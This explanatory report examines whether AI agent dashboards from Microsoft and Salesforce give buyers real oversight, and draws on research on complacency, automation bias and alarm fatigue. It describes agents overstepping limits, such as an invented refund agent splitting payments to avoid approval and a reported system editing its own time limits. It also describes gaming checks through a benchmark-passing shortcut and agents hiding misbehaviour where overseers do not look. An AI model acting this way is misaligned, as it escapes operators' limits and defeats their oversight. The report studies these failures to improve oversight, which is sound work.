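# Do AI Agent Dashboards Give Buyers Real Oversight or False Reassurance?

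## What do these dashboards show, and what would count as oversight?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. In this report, vendors are the companies that supply agents or the software for managing them, and buyers are the organisations that deploy agents. The buyer's staff do most of the work of supervising a deployed agent.

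Those staff rarely watch an agent work, so they supervise it through records. A log is the stored record of what an agent did. A trace is the step-by-step account of a single run, often with the agent's stated reasons. A dashboard condenses the logs of many runs into counts, rates, scores and warnings, and usually links to the individual traces. The reviewer is whoever looks at these records for the buyer, and might be an IT administrator responsible for hundreds of agents or a customer-service manager responsible for one.

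These dashboards have quickly become ordinary business software. Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its agent management product, Agent 365, since its launch in May. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, offers Agentforce Observability for agents that run on its own platform. The two dashboards differ a good deal, and in both the definitions matter more than the labels.

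### Microsoft Agent 365

The overview page in Microsoft's admin centre is a set of cards, most covering the past 30 days. Microsoft defines the main ones as follows.

| Card | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Agent registry | All agents available in the organisation's catalogue, whether Microsoft, a partner or the organisation itself built them |
| Active users | Different people who sent a prompt to at least one agent and got a response |
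| Agent run-time | Hours agents worked, from the start of each user request to its completion |
| Pending requests | Agents waiting for an administrator's approval |
| Agents without owners | Agents with no assigned person responsible for them |
| Agents at risk | Agents with high-severity risks according to Microsoft's security products, among them Entra (identity), Defender (threats) and Purview (data protection) |
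| Agents with exceptions | Agents with errors in their conversations |

Another card lists the outside platforms that Agent 365 scans for agents. Charts further down group the agents by creator and by platform and show which agents are gaining users. Nearly all of this information is about how many agents there are, who made them, and who uses them. The exceptions card, which counts errors, comes closest to showing whether agents do their work properly.

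An earlier version of the page, current in April 2026, had a different card in that place. Microsoft called it the "exception rate" and defined it as the percentage of sessions that completed without errors, "meaning the agent finished the intended task". The figure measured the opposite of what its name suggests. The more important problem is that the definition treats the absence of an error as proof that the agent did the job. The current page has dropped that wording, but readers could still easily make the same inference from any error count.

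According to Microsoft, administrators can go beyond the Agent 365 overview and, for some connected platforms, open an agent's activity to see what someone asked it, what it did, which tools or other agents it called and whether it succeeded. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) also describes controls that let an administrator block or delete an agent, restrict who may use it and limit the tools it can reach.

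### Salesforce Agentforce Observability

Salesforce's dashboard measures the agents' work more directly, because it was developed around agents that talk to customers. Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training unit for administrators, describes it tab by tab. The usage tab shows sessions, users and interactions, where one interaction is a request plus the agent's response. The effectiveness tab has the figures a manager is most likely to quote. Deflection rate is the share of sessions that ended without a handover to a human representative or another agent, and escalation rate is the share that ended with one. Abandonment rate covers sessions that timed out or ended without engagement. Task resolution rate is the share that an automated detector judged fully resolved. Success rate is the share of interactions that included action steps and "completed without errors", so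 it belongs with error rate and response time on the health tab, although its name suggests a measure of results.

Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* acknowledges that the older outcome figures were weak. A customer who typed "thank you" might count as a deflection whether or not the agent solved the problem. In the 2026 update that the article describes, a judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's work, classifies the outcome based on the whole session. Buyers can read and edit the judge model's prompt, and they can also create their own scores.

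Quality scores come from a judge model too. Salesforce's *Gain Complete Visibility Into Your AI Agents With Agentforce Optimization* explains that the software splits each session into "moments", one for each thing the user wanted, and scores each moment from 1 to 5 for how helpful the response was. Separate scores from 0 to 1 cover qualities such as whether the answer stuck to the knowledge articles the agent had retrieved.

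A reviewer can examine a single conversation by opening its trace. Salesforce's *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents* describes the trace as a time-ordered list of every processing step, from choosing a specialised subagent, through retrieving documents and executing actions, to composing the reply. Each step shows its duration and status, with a green check for success. The trace is available immediately, but the analysis of what the user wanted is typically ready four to five hours after the session closes. Sessions that customers start by email do not appear in the table.

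Alerts cover the hours when nobody is watching the dashboard. Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’*, written when the tool was in closed beta, lists error rate, response time and escalation rate as the three core measures, each tracked in five-minute intervals. The buyer sets a threshold, and a breach triggers an email followed by a default quiet period of 30 minutes.

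### One refund agent, three failures

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to handle returns. Its instructions let it refund up to $200 per customer on its own. A staff member must approve anything above that.

Suppose the payment service stops responding. The agent calls it, gets a timeout and asks the customer to try again later. This is a crash, and the displays handle it well. The error rate rises, the agent appears on the list of agents with exceptions, and the trace shows a failed step. If enough customers are affected, an email goes out.

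A customer returns a $30 kettle from an order that also contained a $130 coffee machine. The agent picks the wrong line of the order and refunds $130. This is a silent mistake, because the instruction is valid, the payment service accepts it, and the customer writes "thank you".

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a $600 refund on a television. A refund that large needs approval, which would keep the case open until Monday, so the agent issues three $200 refunds and closes the case. The agent has understood the shop's limit and worked around it. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning action that goes against what the agent's users or operators want or have allowed.

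*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a real case similar to the invented television example. The company Sakana AI was testing its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

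The coffee machine and television refunds are both silent failures, meaning wrong or unauthorised results that raise no error and look like success. Salesforce uses the phrase more loosely, for rising error rates, slower responses and growing escalations that no customer has yet complained about. Those problems are worth catching, but they all show up in the dashboard's metrics. Alerts on those three metrics would catch the morning's timeouts but miss both refunds.

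### Six kinds of displayed item

The items in both products fall into six kinds based on what they measure. A few are hard to classify. For example, an agent without an owner is more an administrative gap than a danger sign, though it affects whether anyone would respond to such a sign.

| Kind | Agent 365 | Agentforce | Could it reveal the split refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity counts | Registered agents, active users, run-time | Sessions, interactions, users | No |
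| Technical health | Agents with exceptions | Error rate, response time, success rate | No, unless a refused attempt leaves an error |
| Business outcomes | None on the overview page | Deflection, escalation, abandonment, task resolution | Hardly; most would look better |
| Risk flags | Agents at risk, agents without owners | Toxicity score | Yes, if a rule covers the behaviour |
| Quality scores | None on the overview page | Relevance, faithfulness to sources, instruction adherence | Only if the judge model checks the actions against the shop's rule |
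| Traces | Activity records on some platforms | Session traces | Yes, if someone reads the right one |

Activity counts don't show whether an action was permitted. A sudden jump might prompt an administrator to investigate, which is one reason Microsoft gives for showing usage trends, but two extra payments in a busy shop will not produce a jump. Technical health data offers a clue in only one case. If the payment service itself enforced the $200 limit, an attempt to refund $600 would fail and leave an error. The reviewer would then see one failed step followed by three successful ones, but a harmless retry tends to look exactly the same.

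Business outcomes are misleading in this case. An agent that followed the shop's rules would have passed the television case to a member of staff, which would have raised the escalation rate. When the agent split the payment instead, the case counted as a deflection. The agent that follows the rules therefore looks slightly worse than the one that breaks them, and a manager who tunes the agent for more deflections is unknowingly encouraging it to break the rules.

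Risk flags are meant to catch unauthorised behaviour. Pozin and Baroudi describe an alert when an agent tries to take sensitive files out of the organisation, a rule that stops an agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider, and a preview feature that blocks a suspicious call to an email tool while the agent is running. The preview feature intervenes before the harm, which a chart cannot do. But the examples mostly concern data, identity and attacks. The refund agent used a tool it was allowed to use, and each payment was an amount it was allowed to pay. Only the shop knows that three such payments to one customer break a rule, so it would probably have to create its own check for them.

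The relevance score would not catch the violation, because the customer asked for $600 and received $600. Instruction adherence is more promising, and a custom score with the refund limit written into its prompt could in principle catch the violation if the judge model sees the payments as well as the conversation. However, Salesforce's headline figure for adherence is the percentage of responses that score above a threshold, so one violation among 5,000 responses changes it by only 0.02 percentage points.

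That leaves the trace, which would list the three payments in order, each with a green check. The check means only that the step ran. The reviewer has to work out whether it should have run, using a rule that may not appear anywhere on the screen. The length of a trace can also make it hard to review. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, exchanged 90 messages over a single geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The raw log was 7,230 words long.

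### Oversight as a chain

Oversight is the ability to notice a failure, judge it correctly and act in time to limit the harm. For any particular failure, four things have to happen in order. The log must contain the evidence. The dashboard must put that evidence somewhere the reviewer could see it. The reviewer must notice it and recognise it for what it is. And someone must act before the harm is done or has spread. The chance of catching the failure is the product of the four:

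```
P(caught) = P(recorded)
          × P(displayed, given recorded)
          × P(noticed and judged, given displayed)
          × P(acted on in time, given noticed and judged)
```

In an invented but plausible example, the log holds the evidence for 90% of failures, the dashboard shows 80% of those, the reviewer recognises half of the failures shown, and action follows in time for 70% of those recognised. Although no single step looks disastrous, the buyer catches only about a quarter of the failures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.252).

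The word "given" in the formula means that each figure must apply to the failures that remain after the previous step. All the figures must also concern the same kind of failure. A buyer who measures how fast staff respond to crashes and uses that figure in the last line will get too optimistic an answer for silent failures, which are harder to deal with at every step.

Improving visibility alone can raise the product only to 35%, because even with perfect recording and display, the same reviewer and response time give 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.7. Raising recognition from 50% to 80%, with recording and display unchanged, gives 40%. Displaying more can even lower the total. If showing everything raises the display figure to 100% but overwhelms the reviewer, so that recognition drops to 35%, the total falls to 22%. The other steps can't be taken for granted either. Logs from real incidents have had gaps,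 and people tend to check less when a system has usually worked (complacency) or to follow an automated cue instead of the evidence (automation bias).

The refund agent pays within seconds, so only a block or an approval step before the payment can stop a bad refund. A quality score that arrives hours after the session has closed can still help the shop recover the money or prevent the next case.

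### What the people in the chain need

Passi and Singh come at the same problem from the side of the person doing the supervising, and set out four conditions:

- knowledge of what the system can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail;
- observation, meaning that the user can see and also interpret the outputs, the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the tool use;
- control over how the system works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or requiring confirmation for certain actions;
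- intervention in time, by pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Where those conditions are missing, Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal", meaning that an approval prompt or a progress report gives little more than the appearance of supervision. In the agent systems they observed, builders most often emphasised intervention and sometimes control, and played down knowledge and observation.

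The enterprise dashboards have a different balance. They show a great deal, and Agent 365 adds strong controls, but they provide little of the knowledge a reviewer needs. A reviewer at the shop has to know about the $200 limit and suspect that an agent might evade it, and neither product can supply the limit unless the shop has entered it somewhere. The people who can see a problem may also be unable to act on it. In Agent 365, only two administrator roles can approve agents or assign owners; people in other roles can monitor the gaps, as Microsoft puts it, but "can't take administrative action". There are good security reasons for this restriction, but the person who notices a problem may have to find somebody else to fix it, which lowers the last figure in the chain.

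Passi and Singh base their account on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it doesn't measure how often errors are caught, and a shop's work is different. One of their cases is still relevant. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A dashboard that relied on output checks alone would have marked the run as correct.

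### The case for visibility, and the test

Vendors have a serious argument for these products. Salesforce points out that without monitoring, teams learned that an agent was struggling from support tickets and angry emails, after the damage was done. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so some kind of summary is necessary. Even an inventory that contains nothing about agents' behaviour is useful, because an administrator cannot block an agent that nobody knows exists. Agent 365 now looks for agents that employees have installed on their own machines. In TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce 3 lifts the hood on observability*, the analyst Rebecca Wettemann also argues that buyers have to be able to understand, monitor and manage agents before deploying them to customers. Salesforce has since removed the extra data charge for its standard monitoring, so buyers who used to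 limit access to one or two people can give it to everyone involved.

Salesforce also gives a worked example of the whole loop, set in a fictional resort. An agent's answers about cancellations score 2.8 out of 5, and 67% of those sessions are escalated to staff. The manager filters for sessions that escalated and scored low, opens the top ten, and sees in the traces that the agent was using two separate, incomplete policy articles. He merges them, and three weeks later the score is 4.3 and the escalation rate is 28%. This is a plausible account of how traces lead to a repair, but the failure was one that customers could see. The manager started looking because guest services had told him that visitors were confused, and his filter selected conversations that had visibly gone badly, so it would have missed the customer with the $600.

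So visibility is necessary, and for noisy failures it probably works. It is harder to say what buyers can conclude from having it. Salesforce promises "full visibility and control" on its *Agentforce Observability* page, and Microsoft ties visibility to the trust that buyers need to scale. Salesforce quoted pilot customers when it announced its observability tools in November 2025. A manager at the travel company Engine said that the insight builds trust and lets the firm expand its agents confidently, and one at Reddit said that observability "gives us the confidence to scale these agents". The customers' figures cover volume and deflected cases, but not how many failures the tools caught or what share of all failures that was.

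That confidence may be fully earned, or it may be false reassurance, which is a rise in the buyer's confidence without a matching rise in the failures caught. Any item on a dashboard can be tested by comparing buyers, or the same buyer, with and without it to see whether the share of failures caught goes up or only the confidence does. Both can rise by unequal amounts, and the gap matters because buyers act on their confidence. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions a month and fails silently in 1% of them. Staff catch 20 of those 100 failures without a dashboard and 25 with one, so they miss 75 instead of 80. Reassured, the shop extends the agent to 40,000 sessions a month. At the same rates, staff now catch 100 failures a month and miss 300.

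## Why do people who watch reliable systems miss failures?

The third step in the chain, where a reviewer has to notice a failure on the screen and recognise it as one, depends on human attention. Psychologists were studying this step long before anyone sold AI agents, mostly with pilots, plant operators, radiologists and nurses. In many of their experiments, recording and display were close to perfect and the evidence of a failure was in plain view, but people still missed a good part of the failures. They missed them for several reasons, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

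### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people catch fewer failures when they check a usually reliable system less. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

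After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the quality of the routine can't be the whole explanation. More likely, people form a view of a steady system and then stop testing it, while a system that keeps changing gives them a reason to look again. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied.

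Most people who supervise agents have other work. The administrator has tickets to answer and the customer-service manager has a team to run, and neither has much reason to look closely when the success rate has been 97% for months. The 20-minute figure probably doesn't carry over to dashboards, which people open for a few minutes at a time, but the competition for attention does. A buyer who tests its reviewers by clearing their afternoon and asking them to look for bad runs will therefore tend to overestimate how many they would catch during ordinary work.

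### Automation bias

People who trust an automated aid over the evidence make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the aid's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew short simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed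 about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Those percentages leave out how the two groups did overall. Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this line of research, gives average scores from what appears to be the same experiment:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
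|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is the unaided group's total minus the other two rows.) The aid reduced errors overall, but more than half of the aided group's mistakes fell on the 12 events where the aid had failed, and the unaided group made almost none there. The bottom row alone doesn't show that the aid made people much worse at monitoring when it failed.

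The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not explain their errors, at least not in a simple way. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test reported in Aviation Today. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but afterward said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Reviewers' descriptions of how carefully they check are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

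An agent dashboard can lead reviewers into both errors. They may miss a problem because the risk flag column is empty, or accept a bad run because it has a green check or a high quality score. A reviewer who opened the trace of the $600 television refund would see both an empty flag column and a favorable rating. A buyer can't count on experienced reviewers or a second reviewer to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

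### Experts with the answer in front of them

The aids in those experiments were simple warning systems. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece in a situation closer to the reviewer's. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a checklist that marked each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because the student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others read that an algorithm had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought fair.

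A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when the score was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labeled as an algorithm's. The raw difference is about 14%, while the 22% in the paper's abstract comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and location. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

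The AI label therefore has a modest effect, and in only one direction. It is more worrying that, even with the answer key on the page, teachers' grades still had on average between 46% and 64% of the original error, depending on the version and the label. Goulas and colleagues note that the teachers anchored strongly on the proposed score, meaning that their own judgement shifted towards it. A judge model's 4.6 out of 5 next to a conversation could influence a reviewer in the same way, and the label on the score may matter less than whether the reviewer sees it first.

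Goulas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as competent. That explanation fits poorly with the study's own ratings, which teachers gave after they had graded, because they rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader in both versions. The differences between groups of teachers are also uncertain, but deference to the harsh AI score appeared among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, and not clearly among the others. These findings give an organisation no reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be less deferential when they supervise agents.

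The survey involved no real student or consequences, so teachers may have taken less care than usual. But every teacher had an error to find, while people who review agent runs usually have none, and that changes how people search.

### Rare failures

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which summarises their experiment, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In a thousand pictures, they would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. Most people would notice only that there are fewer misses, even though the detection rate is much worse.

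When failures are rare, it makes statistical sense, up to a point, for searchers to become more reluctant to answer "yes". Suppose that a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. If half of all cases are bad, a reviewer should flag a case as soon as the evidence favours "bad". If only 1% are bad, the reviewer should wait until the evidence is 99 times as likely to come from a bad case as from a good one. But the two errors are seldom equally harmful. A second look at a refund takes a few minutes, while a missed tumour can be fatal. Haste also causes misses. People who have answered "nothing there" many times in a row begin to answer before they have finished looking, though they can catch some of these slips if they get a chance to correct themselves.

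In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening. Because the images were the same, harder cases cannot explain the difference.

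The frequency of each kind of failure may matter more to a buyer than the overall failure rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seem to have adjusted their search to what they usually found. A reviewer at the shop who keeps finding wrong order lines will get good at spotting them, but that practice may do little to help the reviewer catch a split payment that occurs once in several thousand runs.

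Reading a trace is slower and more deliberate than searching a picture, so these percentages don't predict results for agent logs. But the effect has been found in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. People who read logs are probably susceptible too.

### Alarm fatigue

When failures are rare, most alerts can be false, even from a detector that most people would call good. Alerts let software examine every run so that people examine only the flagged ones, but the software also flags some good runs, and good runs far outnumber failures. Suppose the shop, which has 10,000 sessions a month and silent failures in 1% of them, adds a detector that flags 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good sessions. It produces 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so 86% of the sessions sent to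 the reviewer are false alarms.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm shares of 86% to 99.5% for hospital bedside monitors, and reports that some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off inappropriately. This is alarm fatigue, in which people respond less, or more slowly, because they get so many meaningless alarms.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, an average of one every 30 seconds in the urban and academic hospitals and one every two minutes in the rural one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. A quarter of the low-severity alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes.

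Staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms, but they evidently prioritized the serious ones. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second to the median response time for high-severity alarms, but only 4.8 an hour for low-severity alarms. At those rates, the busier hospitals, which had about 90 more alarms an hour than the quieter ones, would take less than a second longer to respond to high-severity alarms and about 19 seconds longer to respond to low-severity ones.

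That is more hopeful than the usual picture of people who have stopped listening to alarms, and it gives some support to dashboards that separate high-severity risks from the rest, as Agent 365's does. But these dashboards depend heavily on correct ranking. If the software ranks a split refund as minor, the refund joins a queue that people have learned to ignore. The Swedish times also show only how long staff took to acknowledge alarms, not how often they judged them correctly.

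In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of alerts to clinicians, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two processes that can cause the fatigue. In overload, people have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. In desensitisation, people stop reacting to an alert because they have seen the same one so often. A buyer who hired another reviewer would relieve overload but not desensitisation.

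### The loss of skill

Reviewers who can recognise a failure when they pay enough attention may lose that ability over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, observes that designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be an expert. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal work does.

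People who watch a reliable system also gradually lose track of its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation. The customer-service manager is in much the same position after the agent has handled every return for a year. When the manager opens a trace and has to decide whether three payments to one customer look odd, they have little recent memory of ordinary returns to compare them with.

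Drawing on earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge also argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down readings did not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the operator can't check each decision. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and in a silent failure the results do look acceptable.

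Bainbridge also observed that an automatic controller hides a developing fault by compensating for it, so operators don't see the fault until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that works around a broken tool or an inconvenient rule hides the problem in the same way, and the dashboard counts its run as a success.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. People delegate the work that kept their judgement in practice. They also face so many requests for permission that they stop reading what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because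 it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers use people's approvals to train models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour reports of that kind, which will make the next reviewer even less careful. The paper presents this loop as a hypothesis. Its evidence of fading skill comes from several kinds of AI use, including essay writing, and from programmers' own accounts, but it has no measurements of whether people who supervise agents catch fewer failures over months. The old findings on attention and skill make such a decline plausible, but its size is unknown.

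### Do explanations help?

Vendors reply that reviewers need better explanations, reasoning traces and logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but object that users rarely study each detail, that an explanation can be wrong, and that it can anchor the reader just as a score does.

Experiments with simpler AI advisers support them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not increase that gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

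*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. They tended to beat that stronger partner when it was the person and to do worse when it was the AI, which suggests that people often can't tell when to overrule a system that is usually better than they are.

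These experiments measured average accuracy on tasks where people could usually form their own opinion, but a buyer cares more about a few costly failures. An explanation could still help if it points to something the reviewer can check quickly, such as the refund policy clause the agent relied on. A fluent account of why three payments were appropriate gives the reviewer nothing to check it against. Separate experiments would be needed to find out whether full agent traces do better.

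### When is it reasonable to check less?

Treating every unchecked run as a lapse would be unfair, because attention costs money and Skitka's students did better overall with the aid than without it. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations into seeing a single fault in the person and prescribing training, when the causes are more varied.

A simple rule shows when skipping a check is sensible. It pays to check a run if

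```
p × r × L > c
```

where p is the chance that the run has failed, r is the chance that the reviewer recognises the failure, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the check. Say that 1% of the shop's runs fail, the reviewer recognises half of the failures, each catch saves $100 and reading a trace costs $3 of staff time. The expected saving is 50 cents, so reading every trace would waste money. For a group of runs in which 10% fail, perhaps those with several payments to one customer, the saving is $5 and the check is worth it. A reviewer who reads fewer traces as the agent improves is behaving sensibly, provided that the remaining effort goes where p or L is high.

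The argument is weaker when some failures do more harm than others. In Skitka's experiment, the aid added about 11.2 correct responses on the events where it worked and removed about 6.2 where it failed. If an error where the aid failed does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error where it worked, the group with the aid did worse overall despite its higher score. For an agent with access to payments or customer data, the failures that its dashboard does not flag could easily be far more harmful than that. Customers may also bear some of the loss, in which case the shop sets L too low in its own calculation.

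The rule also treats p as fixed and independent of the checking. But a model update can change p without any visible sign. Mitchell and colleagues raise a worse case, in which an agent can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and limits its problematic behaviour to those places. Skipping a class of runs because they have always been fine would then make them unsafe.

Most buyers don't know p, the failure rate. The dashboard can't show it for silent failures, so a reviewer has to estimate it by checking traces. If a reviewer who recognises every failure reads 20 randomly chosen traces in a month and finds no failures, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. If the reviewer recognises only half of failures, the same result rules out only rates above about 28%. That reviewer would have to read about 600 traces without finding a failure to rule out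 rates above 1%.

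## Do people who read an agent's trace catch its errors?

Those estimates assumed that reviewers recognise either all or half of the failures in the traces they read. In 2026 tests by two research teams, reviewers caught about half of a web agent's wrong answers and fixed 39% of the hidden defects in a coding agent's work, with large differences between tasks. Those who missed an error were often about as confident as those who caught one.

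### A web agent on three errands

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace lists the plan and every action, with explanations, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, users could also change the plan or take over the browser.

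Participants in that study ran three tasks at once so the team could see how people check an agent while busy with other things. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

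These numbers describe the final result, so they are not quite detection rates. On the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which it did six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

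The one pizza failure was different. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Checking the cart would have exposed the error, but reading the log more closely would not have.

Many participants checked the trace last, if at all. They looked at the final answer and investigated only when something seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. People who work this way have little reason to investigate when an agent fails silently.

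### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the team designed three summaries of it. The Flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. It mostly left out the order of events.

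Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers per design were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

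The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so a few different decisions would have changed the order. Each design also had its own tasks, and some may have been easier. But the participants' explanations give the ranking some support. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the Flowchart shows little except the process.

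A sensible process can still contain a badly executed step. When the shop's agent refunded the coffee machine instead of the kettle, a flowchart would have shown the right steps: finding the order, checking the policy and issuing the refund. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to check which item on the order the agent picked.

### Faster checking and more confidence

For the last study, the team combined the Specification with the full trace. Reviewers could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web.

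Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the results as effect sizes, calculated as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary). This puts changes in seconds and changes on a rating scale in the same unit. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the figure was lower with the new interface.

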